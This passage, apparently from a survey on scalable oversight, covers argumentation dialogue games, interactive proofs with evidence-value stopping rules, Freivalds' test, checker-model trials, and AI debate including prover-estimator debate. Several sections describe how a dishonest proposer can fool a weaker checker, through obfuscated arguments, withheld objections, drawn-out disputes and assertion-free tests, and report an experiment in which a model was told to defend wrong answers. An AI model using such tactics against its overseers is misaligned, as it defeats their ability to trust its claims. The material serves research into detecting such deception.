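Caminada, in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)*, removes this dependence on the checker. The later game also has four moves:

- The proposer asserts that an argument has to be accepted.
- The checker objects that an attacker of that argument can't be ruled out.
- The checker concedes an argument once it has retracted every attacker of it.
- The checker retracts an objection once it has conceded an argument that attacks it.

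The checker must concede or retract as soon as these conditions hold, and it may object only to the latest assertion it hasn't conceded. The proposer must answer each objection with an argument that attacks it. If any argument comes up twice, as an assertion or an objection, the game ends and the proposer loses, because it has the burden of proof. The proposer wins if the checker concedes the opening argument.

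The patch dialogue now takes ten moves. The proposer asserts A, the checker objects with B, the proposer answers with C, the checker objects with D, and the proposer answers with E. The checker then concedes E, retracts D, concedes C, retracts B and concedes A. Without E, the proposer loses, because its only answer to D is C, which it has already used.

Caminada proves that if the proposer wins even one game for an argument, the argument is in the grounded extension. Caminada also proves that for any argument in the grounded extension, the proposer has a strategy that wins whatever the checker does. The strategy uses a number for each argument. An accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has no attackers. A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers. For the patch, E gets 1, D gets 2, C gets 3, B gets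 4 and A gets 5. The proposer always answers with the lowest-numbered accepted argument available, so it answers D with E.

A careless proposer could answer D with C instead, and would then lose by repetition even though A is in the grounded extension. One lost game therefore doesn't show that an argument is unjustified, because the proposer may have played badly.

### Who must be able to win, and against whom

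The Standard Grounded Game is older and even simpler. The players take turns attacking each other's last argument, the proposer may not repeat an argument, and whoever moves last wins. Suppose an argument has two attackers, one that the proposer can answer and one that it can't. If the checker chooses the first, the proposer wins even though its argument is unjustified. Only a winning strategy, which covers every objection the checker might choose, shows that the argument is in the grounded extension.

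| Game | Does one win show that the argument is justified? | If it is justified, can the proposer win against any checker? | Moves needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Grounded Game | no | yes | can grow exponentially |
| Caminada and Podlaszewski | yes | no | linear |
| Caminada | yes | yes | linear |

The last column matters to a person with limited time. Caminada describes a family of layered graphs in which the number of branches in a Standard Grounded Game strategy doubles with every two extra layers. With 21 layers and 44 arguments, the strategy needs 2,048 branches, while Caminada's game needs at most 88 moves.

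A "yes" in the second column protects the checker, and a "yes" in the third protects an honest proposer. In Caminada's game, the checker is protected against any proposer, even if it doesn't choose its objections cleverly, because it can't concede an argument until it has raised and retracted every attacker of that argument in the graph. An honest proposer is protected against any checker, but only if the proposer knows the graph well enough to follow the strategy.

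A small change to the rules can make the game match a different semantics. In Caminada's game for preferred semantics, the proposer only has to show that its argument can be accepted, and it may repeat its answers while the checker may not repeat its questions. For the patch without E, the proposer wins by answering both B and D with C. This is the correct result under preferred semantics, because {A, C} is a preferred extension. But a reviewer who let the proposer reuse a disputed answer would be applying this weaker standard, perhaps without noticing.

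### When new information arrives

The games so far assume that the graph is complete before anyone speaks. *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) lets the parties add information as they go. A claim can then be justified at one stage and not at the next, so the definitions refer to what the parties have said up to that point, along with anything they agreed on at the start and, in some versions of the protocol, arguments that follow from their statements but that nobody has made.

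A protocol is sound in Prakken's sense if the proposer wins only when what the parties have said justifies the proposer's first argument. It is fair if, whenever what they have said justifies that argument, the proposer can win any continuation in which nobody adds new information.

A protocol that allows only one reply to each move suits disputes that need a quick decision, because the participants have to lead with their best arguments. If the information is fixed, every objection is available from the start, and a careful checker can choose the best one. But if new information arrives during the dispute, the best objection may not exist yet when the checker has to choose.

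For example, the proposer says that the patch is safe because it passed Monday's tests. The checker replies that the patch removes a bounds check, and the proposer answers that the caller has done that check since an update on Tuesday. The proposer's two statements together imply that Monday's tests ran with the old caller, so they don't show how the patch behaves with the new one. But the checker can't raise this objection, because it has already used its only reply to the first statement. If it can't dispute the update, the proposer wins, even though its own statements undermine its claim. Prakken gives an abstract case of this kind to show that the protocol is unsound.

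A protocol is still unfair if it lets players go back only to earlier moves in the current line of argument. In another of Prakken's examples, the proposer abandons one line and starts a second. The checker's reply in the second line contains an argument that would have saved the first, but the proposer can't go back to the first line to use it.

Prakken's repair lets a player reply to any earlier move by the other side, in any line, as long as the reply is relevant. A move is "in" if all the replies to it are "out", and "out" otherwise. A reply is relevant if it changes the status of the opening move. A player wins when the other has no relevant reply left among the arguments already available. In the example, the objection about Monday's tests would change the opening claim from "in" to "out", so the checker may make it. Prakken proves that this protocol is sound and fair, but only for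 disputes in which nobody withdraws information. However, the protocol allows the discussion to jump from one line to another.

Another way to get both properties is to apply the logic after each move to everything said so far, and use the result to determine who is winning. Prakken objects that this duplicates work, is hard for users to follow, and gives the players no reason to obey the dialogue rules. These objections seem weaker when deception is a concern, because a program can compute the grounded extension quickly. The calculation could run alongside the dialogue and flag any win that the arguments on record don't support.

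### The relevance rule

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) extends relevance to dialogues with questions, concessions and retractions. An attack or a challenge must change the mark of the opening move. A concession or retraction is allowed wherever an attack on the same move would be relevant. The turn passes as soon as the speaker becomes the current winner.

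Suppose the proposer first relied on the caller's check, then withdrew that argument and said an earlier function filters out negative values. Further objections about the caller would be illegal, since they could no longer affect the outcome. The rule also stops a player from conceding a conclusion and then questioning the reason for it. A proposer that is already ahead can't overwhelm the checker with more reasons, although it can still put many premises into a single argument.

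The rule depends only on the structure of the dialogue. Prakken admits that it would allow someone to argue that they are owed 50,000 dollars because the earth is round. It also does not stop endless "why" questions.

Code reviewers usually post all their comments at once, which the strict rule forbids because the turn passes after the first successful objection. Prakken's weaker version suits them better, since it only requires each attack to give the speaker a new way of winning or take one away from the other side. The proposer then has to answer every successful objection to be winning again.

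A relevance rule can conflict with a rule that players must keep their commitments consistent. In one of Prakken's examples, the proposer supports a premise with s, then offers a different reason without withdrawing s. The checker later argues from not-s. The proposer has a good answer that accepts not-s, but it is still committed to s, so giving that answer would make its commitments inconsistent. It can't retract s, because a retraction in an abandoned line of argument is irrelevant. An honest proposer can therefore lose a justified claim. Exempting retractions from the relevance rule might help, but Prakken notes that free retraction makes a dialogue less coherent.

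### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the arguments and attacks are given. Caminada's games start from a finite graph that both players share. A weak checker can rely on such a graph if someone trustworthy has fixed what counts as an attack, as in a Lara policy. Otherwise it has to judge for itself whether one argument really attacks another. Even a fixed definition of attack can limit which objections the checker can make. Caminada points out that in ASPIC+ a player may be unable to answer an argument for c with an argument for not-c, even a justified one. This happens when the last step to c is strict, because the objection then has to target an earlier part of the argument. A checker that knows the answer is wrong but can't follow the derivation would be unable to object.

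The players must also be able to raise every available attack. Prakken proves, for dialogues without concessions or retractions, that the proposer is ahead exactly when the arguments it and the checker have successfully defended justify the claim. But this holds only if someone has stated every counterargument that follows from what the parties have said, which Prakken calls a strong condition. No checker can be sure of meeting it in general, because for some logics no procedure can reliably confirm that an argument has no counterarguments. A checker weaker than its proposer will miss counterarguments more often, and there may be some flaws that neither party can find.

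The 2012 game gives part of this work to the stronger party, the proposer, which has to list all the attackers of its own argument. Caminada considers this unnatural and leaves the objections to the opponent in the later game. The older arrangement has some appeal for a weak checker, because if a dishonest proposer leaves out the strongest objection and the checker finds it anyway, the omission is on record.

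A further assumption is that the checker doesn't concede too early. A tired reviewer might, but this is the easiest assumption to satisfy, since a program can block a concession until the rules permit it. Finally, both sides must read each move correctly, including which earlier move it answers. This is trivial with formal moves but much harder with ordinary prose.

### What a missed attack does

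In the patch example without E, the proposer can win if the checker doesn't notice D, that the caller's check misses negative values. The proposer asserts A, the checker objects with B, and the proposer answers with C. The checker knows of no attack on C, so it concedes C, retracts B and concedes A. Every move is legal, and A is in the grounded extension of the graph the players have built, but the proposer could not have won if the graph had included D.

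The private tests can also hide an attack of this kind. Suppose they contain no assertions, so they would pass whatever the function did. This is a decisive objection to E, but only the proposer can see it, so the checker has to concede E even if it follows every rule.

*A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) describes a system in which a claim succeeds if it is acceptable in the graph that the players build from the rules and assumptions they state. Fan and Toni note that players may make up rules or withhold information, so the result need not reflect what they know.

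Their main example, from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, also shows how much one missing assumption can matter. Two jurors discuss whether a boy is innocent. They dismiss the first witness because the second contradicts him, and the second because of poor eyesight. On these arguments, the boy's innocence is in the grounded extension. But the jurors never say that the contradiction counts only if the second witness is believable. If they added that assumption, the second witness's poor eyesight would undermine the contradiction, so the first witness's testimony would stand and the claim of innocence would fail.

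The proposer can also lose a sound claim by overlooking a reply such as C. But if the proposer is the stronger party, it will probably overlook fewer replies than the checker overlooks objections, so the errors will tend to favour acceptance. Suppose D attacks C, C doesn't attack D, and nobody has an answer to D. The checker must find both B and D to defeat the claim. If it has an independent 80% chance of finding each, an unsafe patch is accepted 36% of the time. In general, if the checker must find k objections and has an independent chance p of finding each, the claim survives with probability 1 − pᵏ. With five objections at 80% each, that is 67%, so a dishonest proposer gains by drawing out the argument.

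Prakken's repair helps somewhat because it leaves earlier moves open to new replies. A checker that discovers D a day late can still use it against C and change the status of the patch. However, Prakken's protocol does not include rules for ending a dispute, so the system around it has to keep the case open and let the reviewer undo the merge.

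## Checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim

In a dialogue game, the checker catches a false claim only if it finds the right objection, and a checker weaker than the proposer will often miss it. In an interactive proof, the checker picks its challenges at random from a set, some of which a false claim must fail, so it doesn't have to work out the right objection. It can also calculate how likely it is to accept a false claim.

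Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, as a new way of communicating a proof. The recipient has to ask questions, and can't just read a finished text. The proofs are probabilistic. For a statement n bits long, the paper suggests a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of accepting it if it is false, and an equally small chance of failing to accept it if it is true. Later researchers proved that an efficient checker of this kind can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take enormously long.

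### Asking "why" and running a check

A proposer that is good at inventing reasons can defend a false claim against any number of "why" moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a challenge as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the proposer answers. "Do your private tests cover −1?" doesn't qualify, because a dishonest proposer can say yes. The question may still help the checker decide what to look at next.

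The known chance has to hold for every way the claim could be false, which is hard to achieve for software. Suppose the checker runs the patched function on random 32-bit positions. If the function wrongly accepts all negative positions, each run has a one-half chance of exposing the fault, and five runs would miss it only once in 32 times. But the patch might instead fail for a single number, and a checker that doesn't know which fault to expect would need about 13 billion successful runs to bring its risk of missing such a fault below 5%. Zhang and colleagues accept that their guarantees may not be available for claims about how a program behaves on every input.

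### How passed checks add up

In this protocol, the claim stays fixed and the checker has at most T rounds. Before the dialogue starts, the checker chooses an error limit δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a false claim. Each round is for either clarification or evidence. In a clarification round, the checker can ask for an explanation, which uses up one of the T rounds but adds nothing towards acceptance. In an evidence round, it runs a prescribed check on the proposer's answer.

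Two numbers describe an evidence round. The false-pass bound, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes the check if the checker performs it correctly. The execution bound, c, is a lower limit on the probability that the checker does perform it correctly. Together they limit the probability that a false claim passes the check as this checker actually performs it:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

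The checker keeps a running total called the evidence value, M, which starts at 1. After each evidence round it changes as follows:

- If the check passes, M becomes M/q̄.
- If the check fails, M becomes 0 and the checker rejects the claim.

The checker accepts as soon as M reaches 1/δ, and rejects by default if the rounds run out first. With an error limit δ of 5%, the threshold is 20. Passing a check with q̄ = 0.5 doubles M, so five passes bring it to 32 and the checker accepts. Passing a check with q̄ = 0.95 raises M by only about 5%. M measures how surprising the run of passes would be if the claim were false. It is not the probability that the claim is true, or the odds.

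### Why a false claim rarely gets through

Zhang and colleagues prove that the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the proposer uses. The argument has four steps:

1. The checker performs the check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim then fails with probability at least 1 − q. The claim therefore fails with probability at least c(1 − q) and passes with probability at most q̄.
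2. M becomes M/q̄ after a pass and 0 after a failure, so its expected value after the round is at most q̄ × M/q̄, which is M.
3. M starts at 1 and never grows on average, so its expected value is still at most 1 when the review stops.
4. M is never negative, and it is at least 1/δ whenever the checker accepts. Its expected value is therefore at least 1/δ times the probability of acceptance. Since this can't exceed 1, the probability of acceptance is at most δ.

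A gambler is in the same position in a casino where no game has odds in his favor. If he arrives with one dollar, his chance of ever holding 20 dollars is at most 5%, however he bets and whenever he leaves.

The proof doesn't assume that the rounds are independent, so it holds even if the proposer adapts each answer to everything said before. It also holds if the checker looks at M after every round and accepts once M is high enough, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

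However, both bounds must hold after every possible dialogue. The structure of the task can ensure this for q, but it is much harder to establish for c, because c describes a person. Zhang and colleagues point out that a proposer could give accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder to perform correctly, so an average success rate across reviewers wouldn't be enough. Nobody has yet measured whether people can perform such checks reliably.

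### What an honest proposer can count on

The guarantee for true claims needs a third number, a, which is a lower limit on the probability that an honest proposer's answer is adequate. An adequate answer is truthful and checkable, and gives the checker everything the check needs. In each round, the proposer answers adequately and the checker performs the check correctly with probability at least a × c. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold, and K is within the round budget, then

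probability of accepting a true claim ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

The guarantee for false claims assumes the worst case, in which every mistake by the checker lets the claim pass. For true claims, the worst case is the reverse, so that guarantee assumes every mistake makes the claim fail. An actual review may do better than either bound, but a designer can't rely on that.

Each extra round lowers both the bound on false acceptances and the bound on true acceptances. The limit on false acceptances therefore sets a minimum number of rounds, and the target for true acceptances sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum exceeds the maximum, and then the bounds can't guarantee both targets for any number of rounds.

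### A schedule with 20 requirements

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. Suppose there are eight sessions, and twelve pairs of sessions share a speaker or a room. The claim then amounts to 20 requirements. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and the two sessions in each pair must not overlap. The organiser writes out this list before the dialogue begins, so the proposer's answers can't influence it.

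Suppose one requirement fails because Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. In each round, the organiser draws one of the 20 requirements at random, asks the proposer for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the organiser draws the requirement about Lee's two sessions, a correctly performed check finds the conflict whatever the proposer says. The false-pass bound for each round is therefore 19/20, or 0.95.

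The following table shows how long the review must be for a 5% error limit, and how likely a schedule without conflicts is to pass if each honest answer is adequate with probability 0.99.

| Checks the organiser performs correctly | q̄ | Passes needed | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 59 | 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.955 | 66 | (0.99 × 0.9)⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0005 |

Even with perfect checking, the guaranteed probability of accepting a good schedule is only slightly above one half, because a single inadequate answer among the 59 can end the review. Raising that guarantee to 0.9 would require honest answers to be adequate about 99.8% of the time. If the organiser gets one check in ten wrong, the guarantee is practically worthless. Letting the organiser repeat a failed comparison before rejecting would help, but it would also give a false claim a second chance to pass,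 so the designer would have to recalculate the false-pass bound.

Checking all 20 requirements would take less work here. With perfect checking, this is certain to find Lee's conflict, and an honest proposer's schedule passes with probability at least 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the organiser performs only 90% of checks correctly, one pass through the list may miss the conflict 10% of the time, which is over the limit. If the 90% still applies on a second reading, going through the list twice reduces this to 1%. That takes 40 checks, still fewer than 66.

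When a single requirement may be the only one that fails, keeping the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5% takes about three times as many random draws as there are requirements. With 100 requirements and 90% correct checking, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser needs 332 passes. An organiser limited to 20 rounds could never reach that number, and would reject every schedule, good or bad.

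### When random checks save work

Random checks save work if even a small error makes a large share of the possible checks fail. Freivalds' test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, has this property. The proposer multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and claims that the product is C. Repeating the multiplication by the standard method takes about n³ steps.

The checker instead picks a random vector r of n zeros and ones. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. Each of these three products takes only about n² steps. If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr are always equal.

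Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, gives a small example. A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, so A(Br) is just r. The proposer wrongly gives C as a matrix with 0, 1 in both rows. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
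| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | fails |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | passes |

Half of the vectors expose the error here, and at least half do for any wrong C of any size. Let D be the difference AB − C, and suppose its entry in row j and column k is not zero. Changing the k-th entry of r from 0 to 1, with the other entries fixed, adds that nonzero value to the j-th entry of Dr, so the j-th entry can't be zero both times. At least one vector in each such pair therefore exposes the error.

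Each test therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing a false claim, even if the proposer has changed only one entry out of a million. Five tests reduce that chance to at most 1/32, or about 3%. For n = 1,000, the five tests take about 15 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the standard method.

The test can be even stronger in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. *Maverick* (2026), which is about verifying the computations of a language model that runs on someone else's hardware, draws the entries of r from the whole field, so a wrong product passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. Modulo 101, a single test would meet a 5% limit. But *Maverick* also notes that the test saves no work when the proposer has multiplied a matrix by a single vector, since checking then takes about n² steps, as many as the multiplication itself.

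The saving also depends on randomness. Chen proves that a checker that uses no randomness and must be right about every real matrix needs essentially as many steps as multiplying the matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a Lean-formalised proof, which OpenAI released in November 2026, that the number of steps for multiplication grows as n^(9/4). If the exponent is 9/4, Freivalds' test, which takes only about n² steps, is faster for large enough matrices than any possible method that uses no randomness and is always right.

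For a human checker, the ease of each check matters more than the number of arithmetic steps. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of reviewing a product of 20 × 20 matrices with the same total effort. The targets are a false acceptance rate of at most 5% and a true acceptance rate of at least 90%.

| Review | Limit on false acceptance | Guaranteed true acceptance | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
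| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% | no |
| Five Freivalds tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | yes |

Direct multiplication would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes, but in the model the person gets it wrong about 6% of the time. Five is the only number of tests that meets both targets, since with four the risk of accepting a false claim is too high, and with six the guarantee for true claims is too weak. Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty of each task, so these figures illustrate what is possible but don't describe real reviewers. Direct multiplication also meets both targets if its assumed difficulty is halved.

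Freivalds' test hardly needs a dialogue, because the checker can run it alone once it has C. The proposer's answers can help locate an error in the product, but the test is sound because of its mathematical structure, which makes a single wrong entry show up in half of the possible tests. The conference schedule has no such structure, so its error stays in one place. Much of the work in designing interactive proofs goes into restating a claim so that any error shows up in many of the possible checks. It is unclear how to do this for a claim like "the patch is safe".

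### Mixing follow-up questions with random checks

A checker that only follows the conversation loses the known chance of finding an error, because a dishonest proposer can keep the conversation on the sessions that are fine. Still, when something looks wrong, such as the proposer hesitating about Lee, a person reviewing the schedule would naturally want to ask about that rather than draw a requirement at random.

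Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve part of each round for chance. With probability λ, which the checker fixes before the round, it uses a random check from the full list. Otherwise it asks whatever the dialogue suggests. If the random check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then the false-pass bound for the round is

q = 1 − λρ

This holds even if the follow-up questions never expose anything. The proposer sees the question but not how the checker chose it, so it can't save its honest answers for random questions. Every pass therefore provides the same amount of evidence, even if the question was a follow-up.

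For the schedule with 20 requirements, ρ is 1/20. If the checker flips a coin to choose between a random draw and a follow-up, q rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the number of passes needed rises from 59 to 119. This calculation assumes that follow-ups never find the conflict, although a sharp organiser may well find it in the second round. A failed follow-up check ends the review, so the organiser's skill can only lower the risk of accepting a bad schedule. However, the longer review gives more opportunities to wrongly reject a good schedule.

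It would be simpler to ask all the follow-ups in clarification rounds and run 59 random checks separately. If half the rounds are follow-ups, this takes about the same number of rounds. It may be easier for a person to manage, but the proposer might then know which questions are the random checks. That makes no difference for the schedule, where the result depends on the records, but it could matter if the check depends on what the proposer chooses to reveal.

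### Evidence that the proposer can't share

Interactive proofs might also seem to offer a way to handle private tests. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser et al., 1989) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that conveys nothing except that the statement is correct. A proposer with such a proof could convince the checker that its private tests had passed without revealing them.

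Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their stopping rule preserves this property if the full exchange already has it. They don't construct such an exchange for a language model. The property is trivial in their two examples, because an honest proposer says only what the checker could have computed from the public records or matrices. A zero-knowledge proof would also need an exact statement to prove, and proving that the tests passed would show little if the tests contain no assertions.

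### Trials with language models

Researchers have trained proposers to pass formal checks, as with neural interactive proofs and Self-Proving Models. The trials that Zhang and colleagues report, however, used existing models without further training. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify*, in which one model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short sub-claims. A second model, the checker, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim that looks weakest. The checker sees the answer and the stated reasons, but not the proposer's private reasoning.

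These trials test whether an answer that survives the dialogue is more likely to be right. They don't test the theorems, because the checking model runs no prescribed checks, keeps no evidence value, and may accept before asking anything. An answer counts as accepted only if the proposer never switched to another option, since that would be a new claim.

The models answered 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). In the table, "the rest" includes rejected answers and those the proposer changed.

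| Questions | Proposer and checker | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
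| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

On GPQA, a checker's acceptance was good evidence that the Claude and GPT pairs' answers were right. It added little information about the Gemini pair's answers, which were nearly always right anyway, and that pair's difference of 6.6 percentage points could be due to chance. The checkers also failed to accept between a third and almost half of the right first answers, which is a drawback for honest proposers.

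The figures for the Claude pair vary between studies. *Trust but Verify* reports that the same two models accepted 77% of the GPQA answers, of which 84.2% were right. In Zhang and colleagues' results, they accepted only 55%, of which 93.5% were right. So a designer can't assume that a given pair of models has a fixed error rate.

On HLE, the Claude pair accepted a larger share of wrong first answers (32%) than of right ones (25%). Chance could just about explain the difference in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest, but acceptance was clearly not a useful sign that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the checker may have lacked the knowledge to test difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. The other pair did much better on the same questions, but it still accepted 37% of the wrong first answers, and 110 of the 268 answers it accepted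 were wrong. Someone who wanted an error limit of 5% could not have used either pair.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on the GPQA questions. They gave the proposer, Sonnet 4.6, the right answer to each question but told it to defend a wrong one, without telling the checker, Haiku 4.5. In the first version, Sonnet only had to pick a plausible wrong option and argue for it. In the second, they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and mentioned that the checker was a smaller model. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%) in the first version and 18 of 198 (9.1%) in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

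Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate ones, passing 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (14.9%), though these numbers are small. The likely reason is that the questions were different. Sonnet made honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it, and these were probably hard for Haiku too, whereas the deliberately wrong answers covered all 198 questions, including many on which Haiku could recognise a bad argument. The 6% and 9% may be too optimistic for questions whose answers the checker doesn't know, which is where it most needs protection.

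The experiment also tests only two ways of deceiving the checker, whereas the soundness theorem covers all of them. Models that act as judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a proposer could exploit such biases. Neither proposer in the experiment had practised against Haiku, and one that had might deceive it much more often.

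## Arguments too large to check: obfuscation and the prover-estimator protocol

An organiser can check all 20 requirements of a conference schedule. The argument for a large program or a research result may have thousands of steps, more than any person has time to read. A reviewer can instead split the claim into subclaims, choose one, split that again, and continue until what remains is small enough to judge directly.

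Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this the basis of a 2018 proposal called AI debate. A second model, the opponent, looks for flaws in the proposer's case, and a person decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pull request. The opponent says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the production system uses a different version. The person then only has to check which version the production system uses.

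If each claim splits into two, ten rounds lead to one of 1,024 final statements, and the person judges only that one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves bounds on how much of a debate the judge must examine. It uses a similar scheme, in which one debater works through a computation and the other points to a single alleged error.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that interactive proofs with a single proposer can, in theory, settle the same large class of problems as debate, but only if every step is described mathematically. With a second model as opponent, some steps can instead consist of asking a person, whose judgement nobody can write down as a formula. However, the 2018 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always identify the false subclaim.

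### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate by having people argue about physics problems that were hard for the judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps contains the error.

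For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime. A dishonest proposer claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the opponent can't identify it without finding a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no known efficient method does this for a product of two large random primes. The proposer doesn't know where the factors are either.

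Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. The proposer picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues for both A and "if A then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The proposer then defends each in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

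A checker with time for 20 of these statements has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. For a 95% chance, it would have to check 973. The opponent can't tell the checker which statement is false, and can only say that one of them must be.

### Two rules that fail

Suppose the opponent loses unless it leads the checker to a false statement. An opponent that has to guess then beats the 1,024-statement argument once in 1,024 debates. The proposer can build the argument easily, but the opponent would need to solve a problem that may be practically impossible. Training models under this rule would reward the proposer for making arguments large and opaque.

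The opposite rule requires the proposer to establish every step. This keeps out obfuscated arguments, but it can also reject honest ones, which can be just as long. Even if the checker wrongly rejected only one true step in 1,000, an honest argument with 1,024 steps would pass only about 36% of the time. Barnes and Christiano started writing out two honest arguments about physics and had about 30 steps in each before they were halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final statement, which they considered probably unreasonable.

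*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) avoids recursion, so that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning was short.

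One compromise, rejecting an argument whenever the opponent says it probably contains an error, would let a dishonest opponent defeat correct arguments too. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the checker sees complicated reasoning, individual steps that look right, and two models that disagree about whether there is a mistake.

The checker could tell honest arguments from dishonest ones if it knew that the opponent would have found any error that existed. Barnes and Christiano think this may be possible for the proof that a primality test works, because mathematicians can see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right. They saw no such way to tell them apart in the physics debates. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is not too large or because its conclusion stays correct unless the argument has many flaws.

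### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol in 2025 in which the opponent becomes an estimator that only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The proposer, which they call the prover, must then identify where the estimator is wrong. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

The 2026 version works as follows:

1. The proposer answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
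2. The proposer says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether it makes the main claim true. The proposer gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the result differs in the other direction.
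5. The proposer chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim, and the protocol compares that judgement with the estimator's probability.

The rounds count down from d to 0. In round k, the proposer's reward is

rᵏ × s × (v − p)

where s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator's earlier probability is p, and v is 1 if the main claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. In the last round, v is the person's judgement. The proposer also gets an opening payment of rᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer. The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains.

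The factor r equals 1/ρ, where ρ measures how much small errors about the subclaims can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every split, whenever the estimator is wrong by at most ε about each subclaim, it is wrong by at most ρε about the main claim.

Suppose there is one split, ρ is 4, and the proposer honestly defends a true claim. The table gives the proposer's average reward for three ways the estimator could behave.

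| Estimator | Opening payment | After the split | Person's judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives the claim 0.2, then is honest about the subclaims | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Gives the claim 0.2, then lowers the subclaims to match | 0.0125 | 0 | at least 0.2 | at least 0.2125 |

In the last row, the estimator is wrong by 0.8 about the main claim, so stability means it must be wrong by at least 0.2 about some subclaim. The proposer chooses that subclaim, and the person's judgement exposes the error. The estimator saves 0.05 on the opening payment by lying, then loses at least 0.2. The later rounds have larger weights so that an error can't become negligible as it spreads over the subclaims.

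Suppose the proposer is dishonest and uses the argument with 1,024 final statements. The estimator says that F is false, so the proposer gets no opening payment. The estimator doesn't know where the flaw is, so it divides its doubt evenly and gives each final statement a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the proposer says that one of these probabilities is too low, it nearly always gains 1/1,024, but once in 1,024 times it loses 1,023/1,024, so its average gain is zero.

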